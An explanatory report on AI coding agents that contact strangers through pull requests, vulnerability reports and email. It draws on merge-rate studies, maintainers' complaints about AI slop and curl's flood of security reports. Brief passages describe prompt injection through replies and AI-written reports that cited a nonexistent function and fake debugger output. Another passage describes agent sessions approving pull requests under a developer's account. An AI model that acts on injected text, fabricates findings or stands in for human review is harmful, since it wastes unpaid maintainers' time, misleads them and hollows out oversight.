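# When AI coding agents contact other people: pull requests, bug reports, messages and email

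## What it means for a coding agent to contact other people

A coding agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal in software work, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. Besides writing code, coding agents now propose changes to other people's projects, file bug reports, post in chat, send email and use outside websites. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reported that agents started more than 40 percent of the proposed code changes on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, in September 2026, up from 17 percent in March. That figure combines proposals to an agent's own team with proposals to strangers. Anyone who uses an agent has to decide how far to trust it before giving it a task, and contact with strangers bears on that decision.

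### How an agent works, and how a project takes in outside work

An agent's operator is the person or organisation that starts it and gives it its goal and accounts. The operator types a request, and the agent then reads files, edits them and runs commands until it has finished. This is how a University of Virginia course page describes the agent Claude Code.

A slide deck from UT Austin divides one step of that loop among three layers of software. The model picks the next action, such as running the project's tests. The harness, a program around the model, checks that action against its policy and routes it to a tool. The operating system runs the command, and the result (two tests failed, fourteen passed) is added to the text the model reads before picking its next action. The loop ends when the model stops calling tools and gives an answer.

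The model can affect only what its tools reach. With a file editor and a test runner, it can change files. With a command line, internet access and a logged-in account, it can also message people by running a command. Operators mostly leave the choice of commands to the agent. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, used a classifier to analyze coding sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. An operator who asks for a bug fix may never have considered whether the agent should write to anybody.

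Open-source projects publish their code for anyone to read, use and change, and outsiders usually reach them through issues and pull requests. An issue is a public entry in the project's tracker that reports a bug or asks for a change. A pull request is a proposed change to the code. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, a contributor works on a branch (a separate line of the code's history) or a fork (a personal copy of the project) and opens a pull request, which shows the changed lines, the discussion and the results of automatic tests. Reviewers comment, the contributor revises, and a maintainer merges the change or closes the request.

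A maintainer decides what goes into a project, answers issues and fixes bugs, often as an unpaid volunteer. Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, his seven-year-old terminal emulator library. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he recalls that he might get round to a reported bug if he had the patience and his children had gone to sleep early. He estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he now receives involve AI in some way.

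OpenClaw, a free program involved in several of the cases below, connects an agent to its operator's messaging accounts. The operator installs it on a laptop or server, gives it access to an AI model from a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and links it to apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack or Signal. The operator can then text tasks to the agent or schedule it to run unattended. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. It was called Clawdbot and Moltbot before it became OpenClaw at the end of January 2026, and a non-profit foundation now develops it. By 26 August 2026 its repository had about 388,000 stars, which are users' bookmarks, and 81,000 forks, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*.

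### One bug fix in four versions

Suppose a small hotel's booking program uses an open-source library to turn typed text into dates, and the library rejects 29 February. The operator, a programmer at the hotel, tells an agent to make bookings for that day work.

In the simplest version, the agent copies the library into a private branch of the booking program, corrects the faulty rule and runs the tests. If the fix is bad, the operator can delete the branch, and only the operator has lost any time. While looking through public copies of SwiftTerm, de Icaza found a similar case, in which somebody had apparently set an agent to fix all of his open issues in a fork and had never submitted the results. The fixes were not worth merging, but de Icaza lost only the time he chose to spend looking.

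The agent might also notice that the hotel's accounting scripts call the same code, and message the colleague who wrote them to ask whether they depend on the old behaviour. The question takes a few minutes of her time. Most chat programs let a sender delete a message, but deleting it doesn't give her that time back, and if she has already changed a script in response, the change stays until somebody reverses it. She does know who runs the agent, and can tell him to stop it.

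If the agent offers its correction to the library's own project, it opens a pull request there, which it can later revise or close but not delete. In *Delete an unmerged pull request*, a thread on GitHub's forum, kazitek asked how to remove one opened by accident and was told that support staff delete pull requests only when they contain sensitive information such as passwords. Since July 2026, the receiving project's administrators have been able to archive a pull request, which closes it, locks it and hides it from everyone else, according to GitHub's *Repository admins can archive pull requests* (2026), but the sender can't do this in someone else's project. Once the request is open, most of the time spent on it is a stranger's, as a maintainer reads the description, checks the changed lines and looks for side effects. If she merges the fix, she can still reverse it, but users who have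 installed it keep it until they update.

Finally, the agent might find the maintainer's address in the project's history and email her to ask for the fix. Some mail programs allow a few seconds to cancel a message, but after that the agent and its operator can only send another email, which takes more of her time. Because the email goes only to her, she has to work out alone whether it deserves an answer, whereas any maintainer can pick up a pull request from the shared queue, with test results attached.

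*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. Irreversible actions appeared to make up only 0.8% of the nearly one million tool calls that Anthropic sampled. But they could still occur in a large share of tasks, because a coding task can take a great many calls. If every task took 125 calls and ended with one email, emails would make up only 0.8% of calls. Anthropic's estimate also relies on classifications by its own model, Claude.

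### What a bounded task assumes

A bounded digital task, such as the fix on the private branch, is computer work whose effects stay in a limited workspace until a person checks them. Operators can enforce the limit with software. For example, the programmer Simon Willison describes running an agent in a container, which isolates it from the rest of the computer, and restricting its internet access to a list of trusted sites.

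An agent that is often wrong can still be useful on bounded tasks, because its work is checked before it has any effect and a failed attempt doesn't burden anyone else. Suppose the agent gets the date fix right six times in ten. The operator can run it three times and keep an attempt that passes a good set of tests. If the attempts fail independently, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If the agent instead sends all three attempts to the maintainer, on average 1.2 of them are wrong, and she has to find out which.

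A message takes effect before the operator can check the result, and every retry sends another message. An approval step, where the agent must wait for a person to agree before it acts, lets the operator check the message first, but only if the operator leaves the step on. Anthropic found that newer Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, which Anthropic interprets as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the work. That shift seems reasonable for file edits, because the operator can step in and restore the file, but interrupting the agent after it has sent an email is too late to prevent the effect.

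Tests also help less when an agent contacts other people. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test, compare and review it before they release it. The hotel's tests can show that the program now accepts 29 February, but not whether the maintainer wanted to hear from an agent about it.

### Six properties of contact

Contact differs from bounded work in six ways, and they don't all apply equally to every message.

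- It cannot be recalled. The sender can correct or apologise, but the recipient has already read the message and may have acted on it.
- Others bear the cost. An agent can produce in minutes what a person then has to read with care. Carter (2026), in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, reported that 64% of surveyed maintainers from large projects found that AI-assisted contributions had lengthened reviews.
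- They did not consent. The recipient is often a third party, someone who neither runs the agent nor agreed to deal with it. A project that accepts pull requests has invited strangers, though perhaps not their agents: by Carter's figures 35% of projects have a policy that permits AI-assisted contributions and 10% ban them.
- It is made in someone's name. The recipient sees an account and credits or blames its owner. The pull request that kazitek wanted to delete held no secrets; it had gone out from the wrong account.
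- It can persuade or mislead. A pull request's description argues for merging it, and may be confident and wrong. Recipients may not know that AI wrote it, either. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, looked at submissions that maintainers had flagged as AI slop, their word for low-quality AI-generated work that costs more to check than it is worth, and found that the contributors disclosed AI use in 14% of cases. Some maintainers flagged on intuition, so a few of the rest may have had nothing to disclose.
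- Replies bring in text from strangers. The agent reads an answer alongside its operator's instructions, and an outsider can write the answer so that the agent treats it as an instruction too, a technique known as prompt injection. People can open the same door by hand: de Icaza describes contributors who paste his review comments straight into a chat session and send back whatever comes out.

### The maintainer's review as an added check

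For pull requests, there is a decent argument that contact is a reason to demand less of an agent, although so far it has looked like a reason to demand more. A pull request changes nothing in the library until a maintainer merges it, and before then the project's own tests can run and somebody who knows the code can look at it.

Only the operator checks the fix on the private branch, and the hotel's programmer may know very little about calendars. A pull request inside the operator's own project may not bring in anyone else either. In the dataset behind Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026), a single developer read, fixed and merged the agent's work in 78.9% of agent pull requests. Sending the date fix to the library adds a reviewer who wasn't involved in requesting it. The agent's proposals then need to be good enough to be worth reading, and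 the maintainer can catch any remaining mistakes.

Some maintainers welcome the help. De Icaza writes that over the past year, AI fixes have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right. OpenClaw's maintainers told GitHub that a good proportion of the first-time pull requests they merged came from non-developers. Some of these newcomers had used an agent and finished the change with a maintainer.

Outside review is a useful check only if somebody does it. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, studied 33,596 agent pull requests, 71% of which had been merged, and read through a sample of 600 that had failed. No person had meaningfully engaged with 38% of the sample. An operator therefore cannot count on a stranger to review an agent's work. This is not evidence that bad changes slip through, since nobody merged the unread requests.

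The evidence that bad changes might slip through is weaker, and comes mostly from maintainers' reports. Carter writes that reviewers increasingly see submissions that look clean at first glance but lack coherence, proper tests or an understanding of how the project fits together. About a quarter of maintainers have no check for AI-assisted code, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026), which draws on the same survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. Shortcuts for deciding whom to trust can also fail. OpenClaw's maintainers treated a contributor's number of merged pull requests as a sign of reliability, and people began duplicating other contributors' work to raise their count.

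Careful review takes up the maintainer's time. The argument that outside review adds a safeguard relies on her having that time, when she may be doing unpaid a check that the operator could have done or paid someone to do. The argument also doesn't apply to email, which has no merge step where a project can stop a bad request. It is still unclear whether outside review lowers the trust an agent needs by more than the other properties of contact raise it, and the answer may well differ between a project with ten paid reviewers and one that a volunteer maintains in the evenings.

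## Pull requests written by agents: what happened to them on GitHub

Most of the agent pull requests that researchers have identified on GitHub were merged. This is weak evidence that outside review can make up for an agent's mistakes, because the person who merged the pull request was often the person who had run the agent. The pull requests that maintainers complain about also rarely carry the marks that researchers use to find agent work.

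### Merge rates for five agents

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers Claude Code's first two months, from February to April 2025. The researchers searched GitHub for pull requests with the line "Generated with Claude Code" in their descriptions. They matched these with pull requests that the same people had written without the agent in the same projects, and dropped the ones they couldn't match. This left 567 agent pull requests in 157 projects.

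The projects accepted 83.8% of the agent pull requests and 91.0% of the human ones, and the median time to a merge was a little over an hour for both. Of the merged pull requests, 54.9% of the agent ones and 58.5% of the human ones went in unmodified, meaning that they held a single commit (one saved set of changes) and nobody had added anything after the first submission. In the revised agent pull requests, the later changes most often fixed bugs, and Claude had helped to write some of the later changes in 41.1% of these pull requests. The median description was 355 words long for the agent pull requests and 56 for the human ones.

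Larger studies draw on AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Claude Code. Ehsani and colleagues studied 33,596 pull requests from projects with more than 100 stars. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,799 from projects that met a 500-star threshold, excluding those that were still open or had no comment from a person. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers 9,428 closed agent pull requests, collected from popular Python projects found through AIDev. The table gives the share merged in each study, with the number of pull requests in brackets. The percentages in the last two columns are calculated from the studies' counts.

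| Agent | Ehsani and colleagues | Peralta and colleagues | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% (21,799) | 71.0% (3,989) | 90.0% (6,057) |
| Cursor | 65.2% (1,541) | 71.4% (788) | 53.8% (541) |
| Claude Code | 59.0% (459) | 61.0% (213) | 75.8% (219) |
| Devin | 53.8% (4,827) | 53.6% (3,380) | 37.8% (1,355) |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% (4,970) | 58.7% (1,429) | 69.4% (1,259) |
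| All five | 71.5% (33,596) | 63.1% (9,799) | 77.4% (9,428) |

Copilot's rate ranges from 43% to 69%. Cursor's rate is 22 percentage points higher than Copilot's in the first column and 16 points lower in the last.

### Why the rates for one agent differ

The merge rates differ partly because the studies use different denominators. Ehsani and colleagues divide merges by all the pull requests in their set, apparently including some that were still open, while the other two studies count only closed ones. An agent with many open pull requests will therefore have a lower merge rate in the first column.

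Maintainers of popular projects also seem to be pickier. Codex's merge rate drops from 83% in the first column to 71% in the second, even though the second leaves out open pull requests, which should raise the rate. The second column also leaves out pull requests without human comments, but this could explain only a small part of the drop. That filter removed 595 merged pull requests across all five agents, and even if all of them were Codex's, including them would raise its rate only to about 75%. The cutoff at 500 stars is the most likely reason for the rest of the drop.

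The highest figure for Claude Code, 83.8%, comes from a study by Watanabe and colleagues, who compared agent pull requests with ones the same people had written without the agent in the same project. They dropped 176 of their 743 closed agent pull requests because they couldn't find enough matches. That would have excluded anyone whose only contact with a project was one agent-written pull request. The study also included projects with as few as ten stars.

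The studies also use different signs to identify pull requests written by agents. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues recognised Claude Code by a line that names Claude as co-author, and their data run to November 2025. For these reasons, a ranking of agents by merge rate is of little use.

Merge rates also varied by kind of task. In the set that Ehsani and colleagues studied, documentation changes had the highest rate, at 84%, followed by changes to automatic testing (79%) and to the build process (74%). Attempts to make software faster had the lowest, at 55%. Bug fixes had a lower overall rate (64%) than new features, which work out at about 71%, but of the five agents, only Devin did worse on fixes than on features. Codex's rates were 82% for fixes and 81% for features, and Cursor's were 68% and 60%. The overall rate for fixes is lower because Copilot and Devin, which had low rates on nearly everything,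 account for about 40% of the fixes and only 25% of the features.

### What the rejections say about the agents

Peralta and colleagues read 353 rejected pull requests to test whether maintainers reject agents' work mostly because it is wrong. If so, better agents should fix the problem. They found clear failures by the agent, such as broken tests or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work, in 126 of the pull requests (35.7%). Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplicated or superseded work, and the remaining 33.1% had no recorded reason.

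The 35.7% is a share of this sample, not of all 9,799 pull requests, and is better read as a minimum. Agent failures make up 53% of the rejections with a known reason. If every unexplained rejection were an agent failure, the share of the sample would be 69%.

Among the 600 rejected pull requests that Ehsani and colleagues sampled, 142 were duplicates, more than the 99 that had failed the project's builds or tests. Duplicates can reasonably be classed as workflow failures, since they reveal little about an agent's ability to write code. But a duplicate may be as much of a nuisance as a bug for the maintainer who has to open it, compare it with the earlier one and close it. Some of the duplicates repeated a team's own earlier attempts, but an agent that contributes to someone else's project needs to check whether anyone has already done the work, and a good score on coding tests doesn't show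 that it will.

### Who does the merging

The earlier argument for outside review assumed that the reviewer was someone other than the operator. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, checked this assumption for 2,019 Claude Code pull requests from mid-2026. The pull request's author merged it in 95% of cases, and 90% of the pull requests had no approval from any other account. The median time from opening to merging was under half an hour.

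About half of that sample came from people whom GitHub didn't list as the project's owner, a member or a collaborator. Yet they had merged 94% of their accepted pull requests themselves. GitHub doesn't let outsiders merge changes into someone else's project, so most of these people presumably had access that their public profiles didn't show.

In the wider data on the developers Hua followed most closely, about two thirds of pull requests went to the author's own repository, and only 19% came from people with no visible tie to the repository. These data include personal projects that may have no other contributors. The share of insiders looks smaller in more popular projects. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) collected review comments from projects with at least 100 stars and noted who had opened each pull request. Pull requests opened by an owner, member or collaborator received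 43% of the comments for Claude Code, 38% for Codex and 51% for Cursor. These are shares of comments, so a pull request with a long discussion counts many times and one with no comments doesn't count. Neither source reliably shows how many agent pull requests come from strangers, but insiders clearly open a large share of them.

Farrag found that the pull request's author was an insider for only 1% of the comments on Copilot's pull requests and 7% of those on Devin's, because both agents usually open pull requests from their own bot accounts. The person who requested the work may still be an insider, such as a maintainer who assigns a bug to Copilot.

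One of the strongest predictors of whether a pull request gets merged is whether the person who submitted it also decides on it. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that when the submitter also made the decision, the odds of a merge were 219 times higher among human pull requests and 5,419 times higher among agent pull requests. An overall merge rate may therefore mostly reflect how many submitters could approve their own work.

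Developers who merge their own agent's pull request can reasonably argue that the code has been reviewed. If the agent counts as the author, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points out, then the person who ran it is a second, independent reader, which code she wrote and merged alone would not have had. This argument holds only if she reads the code, and a merge doesn't show whether she did. In *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (2026), merge rates were higher where the records showed more human involvement. The rate was about 48% for pull requests where the agent both wrote and committed the code, 64% where a person committed the agent's code, and 82% where the records named a person for both steps. This doesn't prove that human involvement improved the work, because people may put their names to the better work.

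Merge rates are also a poor measure of a model's quality. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, for 19 days, and its users had to switch to weaker models. Hua followed 297 of them through the change and compared them with 8,908 developers who had never used Fable 5. Access to the stronger model raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3, which is consistent with no effect. These developers were already merging more than 90% of their pull requests, which left little room for improvement. For the same reason, a maintainer can infer very little about what a stranger's agent will send her from a high merge rate among people who approve their own work.

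### Agents without a label

Researchers identify agent-written pull requests by looking for bot accounts, branch names that begin with "codex/" or "copilot/", and signatures in the description. If an operator deletes the signature and posts from a personal account, researchers usually miss the pull request. They may then count it in the human comparison group, which Farrag describes more precisely as the group without detected agent markers.

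One company's records suggest that a search for agent markers can miss most of the pull requests agents open. In *Who Approved This?* (2026), the lead developer at a fintech startup reviewed 786 merged pull requests. An explicit agent marker appeared on 229 of them, and another 428 had no marker and came from the developer's own account. Transcripts were available for 342 of those 428, and in 330 cases an agent session had issued the command that opened the pull request. If the rest of the 428 are similar, a search for markers would have found only about 35% of the agents' pull requests.

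The lead's account also approved 86 of the pull requests in the period covered by transcripts, and an agent session submitted every one of those approvals. The lead may have read the code before telling the agent to approve it, but the public page wouldn't show whether they had. The data reflect one person's habits at one company, so the 35% may not apply to open-source projects. Still, approval from a second account, which 90% of Hua's sample lacked, doesn't prove that a second person looked at the code.

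### Pull requests that maintainers call slop

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose studied AI slop by starting with maintainers' complaints. They searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub repositories for pull requests with words such as "slop" or "AI spam" in the title or a label. After they removed 173 false matches, 1,786 pull requests from 76 repositories remained. The monthly count was no more than a handful until mid-2025, then reached 50 in October 2025, 62 in January 2026 and a peak of 342 in May 2026. June and July, the last two months in the data, had 327 and 335, so it is too early to call May a turning point.

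Projects merged 11 of the 1,786 flagged pull requests, or 0.6%. Maintainers put the label on work they don't want, so the rate was almost bound to be far below the 80% and 90% rates above. The median flagged pull request changed two files, as did the median pull request in a study from before AI coding tools, so maintainers can't filter them out by size. Two thirds pointed to an existing issue in the project's tracker, which would normally be a sign that the contributor had done some research.

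Maintainers gave no reason for flagging 439 of the pull requests. The most common stated reasons were a breach of the project's AI policy (141), changes that made no sense to the maintainer (122) and work that simply looked AI-generated (117). Contributors disclosed AI use up front in 14% of cases, and in another 1.6% when a maintainer asked. Only 4.1% protested the flag or the closure, which suggests that most accusations were fair, although people who have lost interest in a project may not bother to argue.

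The count of 1,786 is a lower bound because it leaves out bad pull requests that maintainers closed without writing "slop" on them. Two repositories, Hugging Face's Transformers and the Python library Click, account for 42% of the cases, which may reflect their labelling habits as much as the pull requests they receive. Part of the rise over time could also come from wider use of the word.

The Linux Foundation's survey, published in October 2026, gives a much higher figure. Carter reports that an estimated 25% of incoming pull requests are slop, and 31% in larger projects. The survey had 234 respondents, only some of whom maintain large projects, so the six-point difference may not mean much. Maintainers who have recently dealt with bad pull requests may also guess too high. Still, they would have to be exaggerating enormously to explain the gap between a quarter of all incoming pull requests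 and the handful of cases that most of the 76 repositories had flagged. The real share is probably well above what the labels show, but nobody has measured it.

Contributors in the same survey describe their own practices more favorably. Carter reports that 61% said they review AI-assisted code line by line and test it fully before submission, and only 5% admitted to little or no review. The flagged pull requests came from 1,074 different authors, most of whom had sent just one, which suggests that most of the slop doesn't come from a few reckless people whom projects could block. It seems more likely that careless contributors don't answer surveys about open source, or that people overrate their own checking.

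*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) takes a third approach, which doesn't rely on labels. It uses more than two million pull requests and issues from 294 widely used projects, and models what would have happened in 2025 if the patterns of earlier years had continued. In 2025, the number of pull requests rose and merge rates fell. The fall was sharpest among people who contributed only once, the contributors in the data who are closest to strangers. Their merge rate was 18.18% below the model's prediction. This is also an estimate, and it assumes that AI tools were the main thing that changed in 2025, but it includes the unlabelled agents that the other studies miss.

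### What a rejected pull request costs, and who pays

None of these studies measured how many minutes maintainers spent, and Peralta and colleagues name this as a limit of their own work. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose found that unmerged slop closes after a median of about six hours, but it presumably spends most of that time in a queue. A calculation with invented minutes can still illustrate how the time maintainers spend depends on the merge rate.

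Suppose a maintainer spends 20 minutes on a pull request that she merges and 10 minutes on one that she rejects. The operator of the agent spends 1 minute on each, to type the request. If she merges a share *p* of them, every useful change arrives with (1 − *p*)/*p* rejected ones, and costs her

20 + 10 × (1 − *p*)/*p* minutes.

At a merge rate of 80%, the maintainer rejects one pull request for every four she merges, and spends 22.5 minutes per useful change. At 20%, she rejects four for every one she merges, and spends 60 minutes per useful change. The operator's time per useful change rises from 1.25 minutes to 5. So when the agent gets worse, each useful change takes 37.5 more minutes of the maintainer's time and less than four more of the operator's.

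If she could have written each fix herself in 30 minutes, the pull requests save her time only when she can merge more than half of them. Below that, she would do better to close them all unread and write the fixes herself. One blogger quoted by Afroz and colleagues seems to have been in that position, complaining that "rejecting them takes more time than just writing the code".

The operator could help by checking the work before he sends it. Suppose that in the 20% case he spends 5 extra minutes testing each of the five attempts, then sends the good one and holds back enough of the bad ones to raise the merge rate to 80%. He now spends 30 minutes per useful change instead of 5, while she spends 22.5 instead of 60. Together they save 12.5 minutes, but he spends 25 minutes more, so he has little reason to check unless he cares about her time or the project requires it. Project policies and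 GitHub's new limits on pull requests are, roughly, attempts to give him a reason.

The result depends heavily on how fast she can spot a bad pull request. If a rejection takes 30 seconds instead of 10 minutes, she spends only 22 minutes per useful change at the 20% merge rate, and the bad pull requests are more annoying than burdensome. Some maintainers seem to be moving toward quick rejections, judging by the 117 pull requests flagged only because they looked AI-generated. But they will sometimes turn away a good fix, or a newcomer who wrote the code by hand.

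The Decoder's *Study maps developer frustration over AI slop* mentions a team with six reviewers and 30 pull requests a day. At 10 minutes per rejection and a 20% merge rate, reviewing them would take each reviewer an hour a day and yield six useful changes. Reviewers in the same discussions complained that they had become unpaid prompt engineers, because contributors fed review comments straight back to an AI model.

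### 575 pull requests by invitation

In one case, the agent's operator was also the maintainer. On 17 March 2026, a Perl maintainer set up a bot called koan on his own Claude account to find and fix problems in the libraries he looked after. He reports in *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* that he merged 575 of its pull requests across 20 repositories and published 58 new releases. The bot could propose changes but could not merge them. He writes that he reviewed every pull request, rejected some and sent others back for an explanation. He doesn't say how many he rejected, so there is no merge rate to compare with the others.

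He said the work was worth having. It included fixes for memory leaks, security holes and old bugs that users had reported but nobody had found time for. He paid $100 a month for the bot's subscription and spent his own time dealing with every bad pull request, so he had the incentive that the operator in the calculation lacked. He could also switch the bot off whenever he fell behind.

It is disputable whether the maintainer kept up with the reviews. 575 pull requests in three weeks is about 27 a day, which would take four and a half hours to review every day, including weekends, at 10 minutes each. A critic in the comments linked to two changes that he thought no careful reviewer would have accepted. The maintainer replied that he remembered both decisions and stood by them, although one of the changes had broken other people's software and he had needed to fix it.

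Several of the releases failed tests. Volunteers who test Perl libraries on many different systems reported 103 failures for one release of IPC-Run, a library for running other programs, and none for the version released five days later. Another library, YAML-Syck, went from 52 failures to none, then to 86 in a later release with a different fault. The maintainer argues that the failures were useful because they exposed systems that his own tests had never covered. He writes that the packagers of Gentoo, a version of Linux, came close to banning his libraries because they assumed he was releasing AI code without reading it.

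One commenter suggested trial releases, so that the volunteers could find problems before ordinary users did. The maintainer doubted that this would help, because most of the problems had been in other people's programs that relied on his libraries. He had agreed to deal with the bot, but a change to XML-Parser, one of the most widely used of the 20 libraries, caused outages for users, third parties who had not agreed to this.

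## Security reports to curl

curl is a free program and library that transfers data over networks. Daniel Stenberg, who founded it almost thirty years ago and still leads it, estimates that about thirty billion copies run in phones, cars, televisions and servers. During 2025, people sent the project more and more reports of security flaws that didn't exist, many of which AI models had written. By April 2026 the invented flaws had nearly stopped arriving, and accurate reports were coming in so fast that the maintainers struggled to keep up. As far as anyone can tell, people sent most of these reports themselves, although when the maintainers asked a question, the answer often came from an AI model. An agent that sends its own reports would put the same load on the same few readers.

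### Why a false report costs more than a weak pull request

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, for example to read somebody's data or run code on their machine. If a reported vulnerability is real, users are exposed until the project fixes it, so curl's maintainers put security reports ahead of nearly everything else. They have traditionally discussed each report in private, because attackers could learn where to look from a public discussion. This means that only a small team can read the reports, whereas any contributor can help sort pull requests.

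Automatic tests can't screen vulnerability reports the way they screen pull requests. About 200 test jobs run on a pull request to curl, and nobody has to look at it until it passes them. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, gives this as the reason that AI-written pull requests hadn't been a problem for the project. A vulnerability report is an argument in prose, so somebody has to find the code it refers to, try to reproduce the attack, and check whether curl's documentation already warns about the behaviour.

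Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, describes a May 2025 report of a supposed new attack on curl's code for HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's transfer protocol. The report included a proof of concept, setup details and debugger output. The function said to be at fault did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg said he wasted far too much time on the report.

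curl's team can't safely close security reports just because they look AI-generated, as some maintainers do with pull requests. If one in twenty is real, closing them all unread would leave real flaws in billions of devices, and at least one stranger would know about each of them.

A report can keep taking up maintainers' time after they reject it. In December 2025, curl fixed a bug that could only matter if a user connected to a hostname beginning with a dot, which the internet's naming system doesn't allow. The team declined to give it a CVE, the public identifier for a known vulnerability. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that settles such disputes. Stenberg had to explain the decision in February, May and June before MITRE agreed with him.

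### Bounties, and the flood of 2025

A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a real vulnerability. curl began offering bounties in April 2019 through HackerOne, a website that handles such reports. They ranged from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, and a separate programme, the Internet Bug Bounty, supplied the money. By the time curl's programme ended, it had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each.

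Most reports were wrong even before AI slop became common. In spring 2025, six years in, Stenberg posted a tally of 520 reports. Of these, 78 described confirmed vulnerabilities and 104 described bugs that weren't vulnerabilities. He had marked only 11 as AI slop, and the remaining 327 were wrong in other ways. Over the next nine months, the team confirmed only nine more vulnerabilities.

Meanwhile, the number of reports curl received through HackerOne rose from 86 in 2024 to 181 in 2025, as Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] January 2, 2026*, one of his weekly emails. The share that the team confirmed fell from above 15% to below 5%. In one December week it received twelve reports and confirmed none, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*. Seven more arrived within sixteen hours in January. Some described real bugs but none was a vulnerability, Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's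 week] January 16, 2026*, and the total for the year had reached twenty.

Brockmeier's account of a February 2026 talk describes three ways Stenberg had already tried to reduce the number of bad reports. He added a required question about AI use to the submission form, but after the first three or four reports, people stopped admitting to it. He banned people who sent slop, but they could open new accounts the next day. He also mocked the worst reports in public, which helped a little but not enough.

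All three rely on the reporter having something to lose, and most of the reporters were strangers using aliases. One of them told Stenberg that the mockery had ruined their professional life. He thought this was exaggerated, since he didn't know the person's name or even their continent, but he conceded that some of his targets might be teenagers who had made a single mistake. He kept mocking reporters anyway because he considers it one of the better ways to teach people not to report what they don't understand and can't reproduce.

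The bounty still gave people a reason to submit invented reports. Even if only one in a hundred had got past the team, the minimum reward would have made each one worth $5 on average, for perhaps a few minutes of typing. Stenberg announced in January that the bounty would end on the last day of the month. He had considered charging reporters a fee instead, but international payments and refunds would have made more work, and a fee would also have put off some people with real findings. A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 per report and paying back $20 if it was accepted, so a reporter would need to be right half the time to break even.

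### From invented flaws to real ones

The effect of ending the bounty was unclear for the first two weeks. On 4 February Stenberg posted that it might not make much difference. Eight days later, Stenberg, in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, said that fewer reports were arriving, but that slop had already reached the new inbox.

The inbox was new because curl had also left HackerOne for GitHub's private reporting tool. According to *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026), the tool didn't let the team label a report as slop, block its sender directly, or discuss it without the reporter seeing the discussion. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, but still offered no rewards.

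The quality of the reports improved from then on. On 3 April, Willison quoted Stenberg as saying that the slop tsunami had become a "plain security report tsunami". In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem, that reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025, and that the team was again confirming 15% to 16% of them. A larger share than before also described real bugs that weren't vulnerabilities. Nearly every report showed signs of AI use.

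The team's position was worse than the recovery in the confirmation rate suggests. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026* gives a rate of one report every 20 hours, which would be about 440 a year. The last two columns of the table are calculated from his figures.

| Period | Reports | Share confirmed | Vulnerabilities | Other reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 86 | about 15% | about 13 | about 73 |
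| 2025 | 181 | under 5% | at most 9 | at least 172 |
| April 2026, as a yearly rate | about 440 | 15–16% | about 68 | about 370 |

At the April pace, curl would receive about twice as many reports that don't describe vulnerabilities as it did in 2025, when Stenberg was complaining about slop. Many of these reports lead to bug fixes, but someone still has to read each one urgently to find out whether it describes a vulnerability. Each confirmed vulnerability then needs a patch, a search for the first affected version and a public notice.

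Reports also arrived unevenly. Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026* that eighteen had come within 24 hours in mid-May, as many as the project would have received in two months two years earlier. Soon afterwards, he said that he was spending almost all his days on security reports and that his wife had, for the first time, voiced concern about his hours. In July, the project refused all vulnerability reports so that its maintainers could rest. One person emailed Stenberg a report anyway, and he ignored it.

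In April, Stenberg guessed that curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026. His later posts imply that it had published 18 by the end of that month. The next three releases fixed another 18, 9 and 22, bringing the total to 67 by mid-October.

### Did ending payment work, or did the models improve?

Stenberg credits the good reports to AI tools and to researchers who have learned to use them well. His figures can't show why the bad reports stopped, because the bounty ended, the inbox moved twice and AI models improved, all within a few months. People who sent slop may have left when the bounty ended, or they may have kept sending reports, using better models that found real flaws.

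The number of reports doubled, but it should have dropped and stayed low if money had been the main reason people wrote to curl. Payment may still have caused the slop, because the people who wanted money could have left while a larger group arrived for other reasons.

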